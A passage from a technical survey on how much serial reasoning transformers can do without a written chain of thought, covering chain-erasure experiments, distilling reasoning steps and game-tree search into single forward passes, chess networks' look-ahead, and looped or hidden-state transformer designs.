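For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model of computation in which each step reveals the neighbours of one already revealed point. Their hard networks have d sections in a row. Each section forks into a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links, and nothing at the fork shows which route is shorter.

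With d = 200, the bounds imply that a run of 1.2ld steps, 20% more than the shortest path, gives the right answer at most 50.25% of the time. A majority vote would need about 7,500 independent runs of that length to be right two-thirds of the time. A single run twice as long can be right at least 98% of the time.

This exponential gap assumes that a model explores one link at a time. A transformer could instead double the length of known paths at each stage, so the result does not prove that transformers have this gap. However, in experiments with a small trained transformer and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, shortening the chain slightly within a certain range meant that many more parallel chains were needed to compensate.

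### The ceiling of a task

Developers usually care about accuracy on typical questions. He et al. define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of depth at most d and size at most nˢ can reach on inputs from the task's distribution, where d and s stay fixed as the input length n grows. Without these limits, the ceiling would always be 100%, because a large enough circuit can store the answer to every input of a given length.

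They distinguish three degrees of seriality, which they illustrate with lists of n rearrangements of five objects:

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | No constant-depth circuit family gets every input right | Lists from A5 in which almost every item leaves the objects alone |
| Average-case serial | The ceiling stays below 100% by a fixed margin | Random lists from S5 |
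| Maximally serial | The ceiling is the accuracy of guessing | Random lists from A5 |

In the first example, almost every list has at most three items that move anything. A shallow circuit can pick those out and combine them, so the accuracy ceiling approaches 100%. For S5, a circuit can determine whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible answers and gives a ceiling of 1/60, twice the accuracy of guessing. For A5, the total is always even, so this rules out no answers and the ceiling is the guessing rate of 1/60.

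The last two results assume a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1. That conjecture is about the hardest inputs, so He and colleagues also show that random lists from A5 are just as hard. They disguise a list g₁, …, gₙ with random rearrangements h₀, …, hₙ, replacing each gᵢ with "undo hᵢ₋₁, apply gᵢ, apply hᵢ". The rearrangements between neighbouring entries cancel, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original list's answer from the disguised list's answer. The disguised list is completely random. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, running it on many disguised copies of one hard list would reveal that list's answer.

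Three theorems follow, and they apply to every transformer, however it was trained.

Suppose someone replaces a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling, because the passes that wrote the chain no longer affect the answer. The answer now comes from the replacement text and one more pass, which together form a constant-depth circuit.

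Suppose a constant-depth circuit writes imitations of the model's chains. Let η be the total variation distance between the imitations and the real chains, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of falling in any one set of chains. Replacing a real chain with an imitation changes the model's accuracy by at most η. The imitation doesn't depend on the original chain, so by the first theorem the accuracy after the swap is at most the ceiling. The original accuracy is therefore at most the ceiling plus η. If a model gets 90% of long random lists from A5 right, any constant-depth imitation of its chains must be at a distance of at least 0.88 from the real ones.

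After the chain ends, the model produces its answer in one forward pass. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute the answer from the question and the finished chain as accurately as the model does, so any work that needs more depth has already happened in the chain.

A distilled model that answers without a chain is also a constant-depth circuit, so the same limit applies. Training can't compress the chain for such a task into a fixed number of tokens. The theorems don't establish how fast the chain must grow, but He et al. conjecture that a transformer whose accuracy on A5 approaches 100% needs at least about n/log n tokens.

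### What happens when the chain is erased

He and colleagues trained small transformers on random lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements from A5. Four-layer models got every list right when their chain recorded the combined rearrangement after each item. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template cut accuracy to 1.5–1.9%, close to the guessing rate of 1.7%. For models trained further with reinforcement learning on lists of 32, accuracy fell from 71–80% to the same level.

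Other models learned to answer without a chain. Their training data included the correct running result at every position, to give them the best chance. Two-layer models could track about 8 rearrangements in one pass, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Each layer therefore handled several steps on average, but at each depth, accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length.

The team also gave Qwen3 models lists of A5 elements, described in words as rotations of an object with 60 named orientations. For lists of four rotations, Qwen3-32B named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time when it could use its chain of thought, and 1% of the time when it had filler instead.

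Erasing the chain also lowered accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The researchers let each model finish reasoning, replaced the chain with filler, and made it answer immediately. Four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and kept 13 to 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, and 69 on the 2025 one.

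Shuffling the sentences of a reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens was about as harmful as erasing it. Given only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B got 33% of problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of problems. This fits the locality theorem, since one forward pass can find an answer in a list of sentences but may be unable to finish the remaining work.

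Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal values as it wrote. When one model worked out whether a count was even or odd, the networks' accuracy stayed near 50% until the model finished counting, then rose above 90%. On common-sense questions, the networks could roughly predict the answer almost from the start, but less accurately than the model answered when asked directly.

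### Whether erasing tells us about distillation

These experiments tested models that had learned to rely on a chain, and a model trained to do without one might do much better. Results on easier groups show how large the difference could be. He and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models the same rotation task with two groups for which a constant-depth circuit can always find the answer, so the ceiling is 100%. On lists of four rotations, erasing lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 60% to 1% on one group and from 65% to 3% on the other, although they had expected it to do almost no harm. On a task of counting marked items in a text, which also needs little depth, accuracy fell from 97% to 17% for the longest texts.

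A four-layer network can learn to track about 30 rotations from A5, so four aren't too many for one pass either. The collapse after erasing therefore shows only how these models normally work, not what their layers could learn to do. Xu and colleagues' counting example has the same limitation, because a constant-depth circuit can compute whether a count is even or odd.

If the conjecture holds, this objection doesn't matter for random lists from A5, because no training can raise a one-pass model above the guessing rate once the lists are long enough. Nobody knows a ceiling for MATH-500. The definition doesn't directly apply to a fixed set of 500 problems, because their length can't grow, so someone would first have to define a family of ever longer problems. The 13 to 33% that the models kept is only a lower bound on what training could achieve.

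### Training the steps away gradually

A more direct test is to train a model to stop writing its steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used a teacher that wrote out its reasoning. A second network learned to predict the teacher's internal values from the question alone, and a student used those predictions to answer.

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler method that worked better. They first trained a model to write the full chain and the answer. They then deleted the first few tokens of the chain from the training data, continued training, and repeated this until only the question and answer remained. For 12 × 34, the chain contains the partial products 48 and 360. The model first learns to write the rest of the chain and the answer without writing the chain's first digit, then without the first two,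 and so on.

The loss jumped after each deletion, which made training unstable. To counter this, Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser's running estimates each time and, in about 2% of cases, deleted extra tokens in advance. The method worked less well when they dropped either measure or deleted tokens twice as fast.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in words.

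| Task | Model | Trained on answers only | Writes its steps | Steps trained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 1 | 100 | 95 |
| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13 | 41 | 30 |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 44 | 35 |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 74 | 31 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38 | 68 | 51 |

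The 2023 method reached 97% on 4 × 4 multiplication but only 10% on 5 × 5.

The model learned to multiply two 9-digit numbers without writing a 246-token chain of reasoning, which made it about eleven times as fast. This is strong evidence that a long chain can be unnecessary, but it doesn't test the limit on serial depth. Multiplication is in TC0, so the limit doesn't rule out 100% accuracy. The model also writes the product of up to 18 digits one digit at a time, last digit first, so later passes can build on the digits already written.

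GPT-2 Small couldn't internalize the whole chain of reasoning steps for multiplying two 11-digit numbers. With part of the chain still written out, it was more than 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with the full chain. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to limited model capacity, but they don't separate the effect of depth from the effects of width or training difficulties.

GSM8K comes closer to testing one pass, because its answers are typically two tokens long. The method closed about 60% of the gap between direct answers and written steps on this benchmark for GPT-2 Small, 43% for Mistral 7B, and only 7% for Phi-3. Phi-3 and Mistral both have 32 layers, so the number of layers can't explain the difference between them. The chains in the training data were only about 20 tokens long, so the results don't show what would happen with the thousands of tokens that reasoning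 models write.

### Distilling several calls into one answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to distil methods that call a model more than once in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, which makes their work closer to amplification. They ran each method on unlabelled questions with Llama-2-70B-chat and threw away the intermediate text. For questions with short answers, they ran the method several times and kept only answers that came up consistently. They then trained the same model to give the final answers directly.

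| Task | Method | Direct answer | With the extra calls | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of some words | Rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Track a coin through described flips | Rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | Remove the bias, then answer | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |

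In the letter task, the distilled model did far better than the method it learned from, so it can't have just learned that method's reasoning. Filtering the training data was one cause, since accuracy fell to 87.5% without it. Practice was probably another, since training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%.

The distilled model still needed a forward pass for each token of its "direct" answers, which averaged about 25 tokens in the letter task, 50 in the coin task and 56 in the trivia task. The two-call method had used 41.5 tokens in the letter task, so distillation removed less than half of the forward passes there.

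Yu and colleagues also distilled branch-solve-merge, which resembles one level of a question tree. In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023), one call splits a task into sub-tasks, separate calls solve them in parallel, and a final call merges the results. The longest path has three calls, however many sub-tasks there are. Yu and colleagues report that this distillation worked for judging the quality of other models' answers. If each call's output has bounded length, the method has constant depth, so the theorems in this section don't rule out a one-pass replacement.

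Yu and colleagues could not use this method to distill complex mathematics that required a chain of thought. They compare such mathematics to tasks that people can't do without deliberate thought. But their model saw only questions and final answers, whereas Deng and colleagues showed the steps first and removed them gradually. Trained that way, Mistral 7B, which is a tenth of the size, made clear progress on school mathematics. The training data also differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that leaving the steps out of training was at least part of the problem.

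### Why multiplication is hard to learn without steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply four-digit numbers. With Deng and colleagues' gradual method, it got 100% of products right. When it trained on questions and answers alone, it got about 1% right, and a model with twelve layers did no better. Two layers were therefore enough to represent the solution, but training on questions and answers alone didn't produce it.

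Each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits. If the two numbers have digits a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the last digit, then the sum for position k is all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, added together, plus the carry from the previous position. The last digit of this sum is the answer's digit at position k, and the remaining digits form the next carry.

For 12 × 34, the sum at position 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. At position 1 it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. At position 2 it is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

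In the successful model, first-layer attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at different positions. Second-layer heads then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could read the running sum fairly accurately from this model's internal values, but not from those of the model trained on answers alone. That model learned the first two digits and the last one early, then one more, but never learned the remaining four, at positions 3 to 6.

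The researchers then trained the two-layer model without any chain, but added a second objective of predicting the running sum at each position. Accuracy rose to 99%. The model didn't need to write out the steps, even during training, as long as the training signal included the right intermediate quantity.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty of long multiplication comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the pairs of digits form a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. That model applies a local rule repeatedly, so it shows that a better layout helps but doesn't fit the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers.

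### Why intermediate steps make learning easier

A network can be trained to predict the parity of a 32-bit string, meaning whether it contains an odd number of 1s. Even if the network has worked out the parity of 31 of the bits, its guess about the whole string is no better than chance. A partly correct solution therefore doesn't reduce the training error, and gradient-based training doesn't reinforce it. If the training data also gives the parity after each bit, the first target depends on only one bit, and each later target combines the previous parity with one more bit, so the network can build on what it has already learned.

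In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained only on final answers stayed at the guessing rate on all four groups tested, even for lists of eight items from a group where simple counting gives the answer. The same kind of model solved that task when trained on running results. For parity, training on final answers gave 66% accuracy on strings of eight bits and 50% on longer ones, while training on running results gave at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs.

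Running results weren't always enough. On one of the easier groups, where the ceiling is 100%, models without a chain levelled off at 25% on long lists. They had used counting to narrow the answer to four possibilities, then guessed among them.

In another experiment, they trained four-layer models to write only every k-th running result. All of the models stayed at the guessing rate, even when they wrote every second result. Four layers are easily enough to combine two more rearrangements per token, so the models probably failed because each written step was harder to learn, not because they lacked depth.

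Easy examples can provide some of the same help. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' two-chain task, a one-layer transformer can start at a given point and find the end of its chain by writing down every point on the way. They proved that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer teaches a simplified one-layer model this method in polynomial time if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Without such examples, even exponentially long training leaves the model almost unchanged.

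Iterated amplification normally trains on questions and final answers, and many of these models failed when trained that way. Its gradual increase in difficulty helps. The trainers also have the sub-questions and their answers, which they could include in the training text at first and then remove bit by bit, as Deng and colleagues did with multiplication. Each round adds only one level, so the text to remove would be short. This could prevent failures caused by a poor training signal, but not those caused by too few layers.

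### Keeping the steps for harder questions

A developer can remove some reasoning chains and keep others. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trained student models on full reasoning for difficult questions and short answers for easy ones. Only 36% of the training examples contained full reasoning, but the students did better than those trained on any random mixture, including one with 60% full reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length may also be better at shortening their own reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that such models can learn from their own reasoning to solve hard problems with close to the computation a direct answer takes, while staying more accurate than ordinary models. Ordinary language models collapsed when they had to learn from their own reasoning instead of imitating another model's.

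Xu and colleagues used the signals they found inside Qwen3-32B to decide whether each question needed a written chain of reasoning. The model could skip the chain in up to 16.2% of cases, across tasks ranging from general knowledge to competition mathematics, with an overall accuracy loss of 0.03. They didn't train the model further to remove steps, so this share reflects what it could already answer directly.

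## Training a policy network to match a search

Board games offer the longest record of distilling a slow computation into one forward pass. The slow computation is a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. The distilled model is a policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move after processing the position once. Because players have ratings, we can measure how well the network plays without the search.

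### The training loop

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method as expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A search finds good moves for individual positions, and a network learns to generalise from them to other positions. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a similar method to train AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended it to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

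For each move in a training game, AlphaGo Zero goes through these steps:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability P and estimates which player will win.
2. The search runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where N is the number of earlier visits, so it favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
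3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates Q and N for every move on the path.
4. The program picks a move at random, with the most visited moves the most likely.

After the game, the trainers adjust the network so that its probabilities match the shares of visits and its estimates match the winner. Suppose 1,200 simulations began with move A, 300 with B and 100 with C. The network learns to give A 75%, B about 19% and C about 6%, even if it had preferred B. The improved network guides the next search.

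Each simulation uses averages that the earlier ones updated, so in its basic form this search is a chain of 1,600 forward passes. A less serial search could look nine half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) by evaluating every possible position at once, then combining the results in nine rounds, always taking the best move for the player whose turn it is. But with 30 legal moves per turn, it would have to evaluate about 20 trillion positions. AlphaGo Zero's search needs far fewer because each result affects which position it tries next.

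### What the search adds in Go

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, then measured an Elo rating of 3,055 for its network alone and 5,185 for the full program, which searched for five seconds per move. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. If the formula held for a 2,130-point lead, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

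The network had still learned a great deal. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion in 2015.

The gap of 2,130 points doesn't measure what a fixed number of layers can't do, because improving the network also improves the search that uses it. The gap would close only if searching no longer changed the network's choices. The searches in the rating games also lasted more than twelve times as long as those in training.

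In Go, a ladder is a forced capture that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. This surprised the researchers, and it does suggest that long sequences were hard to learn.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled a search that stayed the same throughout training. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the transformer evaluates each legal move in a separate pass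 and chooses the one it rates highest. The passes don't depend on one another, so they add almost no serial depth.

In fast games on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2,895 against people but 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap. People resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Many papers call such networks grandmaster-level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, partly because nobody has tested the networks in slow, classical games.

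Some of the model's failures come from its input and targets. It doesn't receive the earlier positions, so it can't detect when a repetition will lead to a draw. Its training data also scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the model could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. To fix this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so the rated player did use some search.

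In their own tournament, the model scored 2,299 and its teacher 2,711. The same tournament included two engines from the AlphaZero family with and without search:

| Program | Network alone, one pass | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a newer network for it, with 191 million parameters, to match searches of 600 positions per move. The network treats the 64 squares as tokens and adjusts its attention to the way pieces move. The ratings below use the same scale as before:

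| Search-free player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Compute per move (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' model | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| New Leela network, one pass | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| New Leela network, one pass per legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |

The new network is stronger than the 2024 model with a single pass and uses about 1/56 of the compute. Some of the earlier gap between networks and searches therefore came from poor design rather than too few layers.

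Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of a small model while keeping its number of parameters fixed. It solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. The deeper models had narrower layers, so extra depth might still have helped if the width had stayed the same.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength. This held down to a search of one position, which is a single forward pass.

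Suppose a network needs a search of 64 positions to play at some level, and we want the same level from one pass. If the network stays the same size, playing compute has to fall by a factor of 64. Every factor of 15 costs a factor of 10 in training, so the training compute has to grow by a factor of

10^(log 64 / log 15) ≈ 34.

Replacing a search of 512 positions takes about 200 times the training compute. This saves compute overall only if the network plays enough moves. If one 64-position search uses a billionth of the compute of the original training run, the network must play about 34 billion moves to save as much compute as the extra training used.

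Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He later decided that the key difference was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

A network with a fixed number of layers can't replace search on Hex boards of every size. Deciding who wins a Hex position is PSPACE-complete when the board can grow, so the argument from the space hierarchy theorem applies. A 9 × 9 board is small enough that this limit doesn't matter.

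Researchers have also looked for trade-offs between training and running compute in language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats a rule of thumb from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson: each technique they studied could cut either training or running compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that using ten times the running compute is often equivalent to using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. For Hex, Jones's equivalent figure works out at about 7 times the training compute.

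*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research institute MIRI, gives an example with GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one model needed 111,300 tokens, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That is close to the rate for Hex. (The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts give about 1.2.) The extra training shortened the reasoning, but 111,300 tokens is still far from a single forward pass.

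The rate may be much worse for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses Toby Ord's reading of two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first improvement would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is reluctant to conclude much from this because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

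### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well in one forward pass might run a small search inside its layers, or it might only recognise patterns on the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of look-ahead in a 15-layer Leela network. The tests used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

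For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the changed board. Replacing the layer 10 values for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was typically enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the values for most other squares had much smaller effects.

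They also found an attention head that carries information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting one attention value in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, sharply reduced the correct move's probability in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe trained on the network's internal values predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The team selected hard puzzles that the network solved, so the results show that it can look ahead but not how often it does.

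*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The seventh seemed close to the network's limit. The traces varied greatly with the type of position, and the network also represented alternative lines of play.

The chess network appears to consider alternative moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified the internal features that mattered most for each of the two likeliest moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their features. Parallel processing suits a single forward pass because it uses the network's width, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search runs simulations one after another.

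### When patterns override calculation

Many of the features that Lin and colleagues found are patterns, such as squares from which a queen could give checkmate. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a different capture a higher one. When the researchers removed another white pawn, which had no apparent part in the checkmate, the winning move's probability rose to 91.7%. A search that tried each legal move and checked for checkmate would have found the win in both positions.

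A network can also avoid a lot of calculation by recognising patterns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognises a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, and finds the only move that draws. A search might have to explore very long sequences of moves to show that neither side can make progress.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at what happens when the two conflict. They applied the network's output stage to each intermediate layer to see which move it would choose at that point. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer, but a quieter, safer move ranked above it in the final output. The network showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too.

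In these positions, the search used for training would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the training target wasn't the problem. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the network's internal values to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the solutions in a separate set of such puzzles. The network had enough layers to solve these puzzles, but tendencies that work well in ordinary positions overrode the correct move.

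### Where long calculation shows the gap

Forced checkmates give a cleaner test of calculation because their length is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the network from *Chessformer* on thousands of them. The network chose each move in a separate pass, and it solved a puzzle only if every move kept the forced win. The third column below roughly estimates how often it found the first move. The estimate assumes that after the network plays the correct first move of a mate in five, for example, the rest is as hard as an average mate in four.

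| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The first move gets harder to find as the checkmate gets further away, so the fall in the second column isn't only due to having more chances to go wrong. The same network solved 93.9% of a random sample of puzzles but only 60.0% of those rated 2,400 or higher.

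Too few layers can't be the whole explanation. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rated 2,400 or higher rose to 68.0%, so with the same layers it could solve about a fifth of the hard puzzles it had previously failed. But its rating in full games fell by 258 points. Training it through games against itself slightly improved both its puzzle accuracy and its play. These gains came from moves it had nearly chosen, and it never recovered a move to which it had originally given a probability below 5%.

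A mate in five takes nine half-moves, so the tree is shallow, and 15 layers might be enough to combine its results. But examining every line at once takes far more width than the network has, and following up only the promising lines takes far more steps than one pass allows. The network does well on typical positions because recognised patterns and a few moves of look-ahead are usually enough to find a good move.

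A chessboard has a fixed size, so the theorems about growing inputs don't determine how far better training could go. For the same reason, chess puzzles have no task ceiling as He and colleagues define the term.

### From games to question trees

The loop behind AlphaGo Zero closely resembles iterated amplification, and Jones calls it an amplification process. The network learns the answers found by a slower search, and the next search starts from the improved network. The results from chess suggest that a distilled model could answer most everyday questions well but miss many that need a long, exact argument. An average score would hide this weakness, as it does in chess, where accuracy is 93.9% on all puzzles but 60.0% on the hardest.

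Games also provide an outside check on training that question trees lack. The rules determine the legal moves and the winner, and AlphaGo Zero trains on the actual winner of each game as well as the search's move probabilities. If the network overrates a type of position, it loses games from those positions, and the next round of training corrects the error. A question tree has no final score, so a mistake shared by the overseer and the model enters the training data as a correct answer, and later rounds build on it.

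A chess search also returns little information from each position, usually just an estimate of who will win. Picking the best of 30 such estimates is easy, whereas an overseer may have to combine several pages of argument. Strong chess play from one forward pass is therefore better evidence that one pass can replace a tree whose calls return short answers than that it can replace a tree that writes proofs or debugs programs.

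Leela still uses search in tournaments, where it has beaten Stockfish. A better network strengthens that search instead of replacing it. Developers could use a distilled model similarly, letting it answer easy questions directly and running one level of the tree for hard ones.

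## Looped transformers and other ways to add depth without text

Running one level of the tree for hard questions adds serial steps through separate model calls. A developer can also add serial steps inside the network by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This design is called a looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model. The idea dates to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and interest revived in 2025, when research groups trained looped models with billions of parameters.

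### How a loop works

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two are entry layers, four form a shared block, and two are exit layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, described the design in September 2026. To predict a token, the model goes through these steps:

1. The entry layers turn the text into internal values.
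2. A small learned layer merges these values with the current state of the loop, which starts out random.
3. The four shared layers update the state.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the shared block has run r times.
5. The exit layers turn the final state into a prediction.

The effective depth is the number of layers that run in sequence, here 2 + 4r + 2. With r = 32 it is 132, and with r = 64 it is 260.

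Looping a model's layers saves memory for weights but very little computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which takes about as much work as running 44 distinct layers. Looping doesn't save attention memory either. Layer 1 receives different values on its second run, so the model must store a second set of results for later tokens to attend to. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the two passes, but this made the model worse.

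Developers choose r in several ways. Nanbeige's developers fixed it at two because a third pass brought only small gains for the extra compute. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Huginn's developers drew r at random for each training step so that users can run the model with 8, 32 or 64 loops. The Universal Transformer could loop a different number of times for each token, adding up a "halting probability" after each loop and stopping when the total passed a threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a small router to set the number of passes for each token.

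If r has a fixed maximum, a looped transformer is a constant-depth circuit, so the TC0 limit still applies. It can exceed that limit only if r grows with the input, as in the logarithmic-depth constructions described earlier.

### Passing hidden values from token to token

A looped transformer discards the final state of its loop once it has predicted a token. Later tokens can use results stored at earlier positions, but only those from the same or an earlier stage of the computation, as in an ordinary transformer. The hidden depth therefore doesn't grow with the length of the output.

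Other designs remove this limit. COCONUT (2024) uses a latent chain of thought, so the model can take many hidden steps before it writes anything. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that this still lengthens the sequence, as a written chain of thought does, whereas looping lengthens the computation at each position.

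The full-bandwidth transformer (August 2026) writes a token at each step. According to Raschka, a learned gate combines the new token with the final internal values from the step before to form the next input. A person can read every token but not the internal values, which form a second path of computation from the start of the answer to the end.

For a 32-layer model that writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, the designs compare like this:

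| Design | Layers in sequence without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 32 |
| All 32 layers looped four times | 128 |
| 100 hidden steps before the answer | About 3,200 |
| Hidden values passed on at every token | About 32,000 |

The extra depth makes training harder to run in parallel. An ordinary transformer can process all positions of a training text at once because the text is known in advance. If position 500 depends on the final values from position 499, the trainers have to run the positions in order or find an approximation.

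There is little evidence so far that full-bandwidth feedback replaces written steps. A one-billion-parameter base model wrote shorter reasoning on MATH-500 and was at least as accurate, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after instruction tuning. Raschka notes that the study didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have the same effect.

### Reasoning gains more than memory

Repeating a layer adds computation but no extra capacity to store facts. We therefore expect looping to improve reasoning more than recall, and experimental results are mostly consistent with this.

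Saunshi and colleagues (2025) compared a block of L layers run T times with an ordinary model of L × T layers. The looped model nearly matched the deeper one on reasoning, according to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026). Saunshi and colleagues also proved that each loop can simulate one step of a chain of thought. Another 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, measured memory separately. Raschka reports that looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics.

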